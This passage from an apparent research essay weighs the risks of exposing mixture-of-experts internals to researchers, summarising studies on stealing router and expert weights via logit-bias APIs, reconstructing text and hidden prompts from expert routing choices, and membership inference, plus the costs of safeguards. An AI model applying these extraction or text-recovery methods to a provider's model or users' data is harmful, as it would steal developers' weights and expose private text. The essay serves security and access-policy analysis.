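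The method relied on two common API settings, one that returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens and one that let users add a bias to chosen tokens' logits. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Microsoft now lists both settings as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Preventing extraction may not be the reason, since the same list includes the old setting for maximum answer length.

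Later work recovered further details of the final layer, but only from small models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. The computation grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a hidden size of 2,048 would take about a billion times as much. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that even a complete recovery of this kind leaves an unknown rotation.

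Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that users who can add biases to the logits can recover the original logits from the chosen tokens alone, even when the log probabilities are hidden. The recovered logits include a shared constant that the probabilities don't contain. This worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases hid the constant in their tests, but it doesn't hide the differences between logits.

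If researchers can add a bias to an expert's router logit and see which experts run, they can estimate how far the logit was from the cutoff by finding the smallest bias that brings the expert in. An interface that accepts such edits therefore can't keep the router logits fully secret by leaving them out of its response.

### Copying an expert

Exposing expert outputs puts far more of the model at risk. An expert isn't linear, so an attacker can't recover it from a few thousand input-output pairs with a simple formula, but can train a copy on them. The pairs are ideal training data because each one shows exactly what the copy should produce.

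In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a million tokens would give each expert about 62,500 input-output pairs if routing were even. Each output has 2,048 numbers, so the pairs would contain 128 million output values, compared with the expert's 4.7 million parameters. A copy trained on these pairs would probably work well on the kinds of token the router sends to that expert, and less reliably on others.

Carlini and colleagues list reasons why earlier methods for copying whole networks don't work on production language models. Those methods can't handle attention or residual connections, they need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, and the models are much too large. Direct access to an expert's inputs and outputs removes most of these obstacles, because the expert is small, has no attention, and takes a vector as input instead of a token.

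Returning the activations inside the experts as well would reveal more of the weights. An expert's last step is another matrix multiplication, so its activations and outputs together determine the down matrix in the same way that inputs and logits determine the router.

| Values returned together | What they reveal | Share of Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Router inputs and logits | Router matrices | 0.04% |
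| Expert activations and outputs | Down matrices | 32% |
| Router inputs and expert outputs | Training data for copies of whole experts | 95% |

*Exploiting the Experts* (2025) warns that someone who has the weights could keep only the experts that matter for one task. However, those experts would still need the model's attention layers or a substitute for them.

If an interface returns the residual stream before and after each MoE layer, the difference is usually enough to train a copy of the whole layer, even if the interface withholds expert outputs. The same is true of a dense model.

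### Reading text from expert choices

The number of possible expert choices limits how much they can reveal about a text. For a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, the limit is

$$\log_2 \binom{128}{8} \approx 40.4 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 152,000 takes about 17 bits, and the expert choices in a single layer can encode more than that. In practice, routing choices carry less information than their maximum, because routers select some combinations of experts more often than others and choices in different layers carry some of the same information.

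Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text they could reconstruct from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in 32-token chunks and recorded which four of the 32 experts ran in each of the 24 layers, but not the experts' order, the gate weights or the logits. Then they trained decoders to predict the text from these records and tested them on 10 million other tokens.

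A decoder that used one token's routing at a time identified 63.1% of tokens. A decoder that used all 32 positions together identified 91.2%, and for 94.8% the correct token was among its top ten predictions. Neighboring tokens help because some words are much more likely than others in a given context. Another reason the reconstruction works may be that a token's identity largely determines its routing in the early layers, though not in the middle ones, as *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found.

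The decoder was tested under favorable conditions, with the routing choices from every layer and training records from the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test it on a different model or on records with missing layers, and they didn't test it systematically on long texts. But keeping the weights private would not stop an attacker from collecting training records from the same model, because anyone with access to a remote interface that exposes routing choices could submit text they already know and record the choices.

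Routing data can expose text to people who aren't supposed to see it, so the data for such text needs the same protection as the text. Researchers who submit their own prompts learn nothing new about those prompts from the routing. But a company might release routing records from real conversations after deleting the words, or leave the records in a log that many employees can read. Serving programs can also return expert choices for the whole prompt, including hidden instructions that the company adds, and for reasoning that the company doesn't show to users.

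Router inputs probably reveal even more than routing decisions. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) reports that in a model trained on genomes, a probe could identify the token from a single expert's input with at least 92% accuracy in every layer. Using the routing decisions of all 24 layers together gave 54% accuracy.

### Totals for a whole request

Adding up the router's choices over a request hides the order of the tokens, which makes the text much harder to reconstruct. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such totals to look for harmful requests without reading them. It measured how many GPU threads each expert used while the model processed the prompt, which closely tracks the number of tokens sent to that expert. In four open models, a simple classifier separated harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.91, even on benchmarks left out of its training.

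They also tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from the totals. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals (an F1 of 0.16) and never recovered an exact name, date or condition. A separate classifier could still partly distinguish prompts about cancer from other prompts (an AUROC of 0.746). A failed reconstruction is limited evidence of safety, because a better decoder may recover more. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoders recovered far more from token-level choices than simpler decoders had in earlier work.

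Routing totals can also reveal information about training data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could tell that a document had been used to fine-tune a model. They set the test to flag only 1% of documents that weren't in the fine-tuning data. With output probabilities alone, the test caught 67% to 94% of the documents that were, depending on the model and type of text. Adding each expert's average routing probability over the document raised that share by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Using counts of expert choices instead worked about as well.

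Routing therefore added to a leak that was already large. The test also assumed that the outsider had the model from before fine-tuning, which would not be true of a model that was private from the start. But keeping the router fixed during fine-tuning didn't help, because the information was in the hidden states that the router takes as input. Wang, Li and Li (2026) similarly found in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning leaves a characteristic pattern of expert use, which someone who sees only routing and output logits can recover.

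### What the safeguards cost researchers

**Returning only results.** The server can run the analysis itself and send back a summary, such as a probe's accuracy. In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, researchers decide which values to save, so the owner of a private model would have to restrict this. One possible rule is that every average must cover many tokens. This works well for expert outputs, because an expert isn't linear and its average output isn't what it would produce for the average input. It doesn't protect the router, for which

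$$\bar{r} = W \bar{h}$$

holds for averages just as it does for single tokens. The researcher loses the ability to explore. Averages would hide the few tokens on which an expert matters most, and a researcher who notices something odd would have to get a new analysis approved.

**Separating batches.** Running each researcher's requests in separate batches prevents a badly written hook from returning another user's rows, and stops one researcher's requests from affecting another's through a capacity limit. It does not protect the weights, and it leaves hardware underused, so experiments cost more or start later.

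**Coarser numbers and noise.** Rounding router logits to one decimal place would hide near-ties between experts but protect the router only weakly, since the errors average out over many pairs. In the test by Tan and colleagues, noise cut the gain from routing data from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6, but only when they added so much that the correlation between the released and true expert loads fell to 0.59. Rounding values or dropping them at random worked no better. For the final layer, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits to conceal the model's hidden size, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such noise can make a model less useful.

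**Query limits.** A limit of a few thousand tokens would be too high to protect the router. Limits are better at preventing people from copying experts, which takes far more data, but they also block legitimate work. Ye and colleagues used 10 million tokens to study expert paths, and Lasy and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 100 million. Limits also fail if one person opens several accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that catching this requires pooling records of users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

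A contract can give researchers detailed routing data while forbidding them to reconstruct weights or private text. Researchers could still break the terms, so the company needs logs and a realistic chance of noticing a breach. Researchers have to negotiate terms and perhaps submit their findings for review, which favors large institutions and could delay results that embarrass the company.

None of these measures covers leaks outside the interface. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how someone sharing the hardware could infer which experts run.

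### Auditors and developers

There is a good case for giving auditors wider access than ordinary users. If the company chooses every summary, an auditor can't easily tell whether a reassuring result reflects the model or the choice of summary. Answering some questions also requires changing the routing. Du and colleagues had to replace router logits throughout the model to find that routing affected its judgments, and totals like those in RouteScan would not have shown this. There are also few auditors, so a company can identify them, make them sign contracts and let them work on a separate machine.

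The developer has the strongest case for limiting access to expert outputs and to other people's text. Copied weights can't be recalled, and one stolen account could expose them even if every auditor is honest. The case is much weaker for the routing of an auditor's own prompts, which could reveal at most a tiny part of the weights and perhaps a clue about the training data.

The 2024 study of OpenAI's models is an example of access by agreement. Carlini and colleagues got permission before extracting any weights, checked their results with OpenAI and deleted the data afterwards. They published the weakness and the method, but at OpenAI's request they left out the hidden sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.
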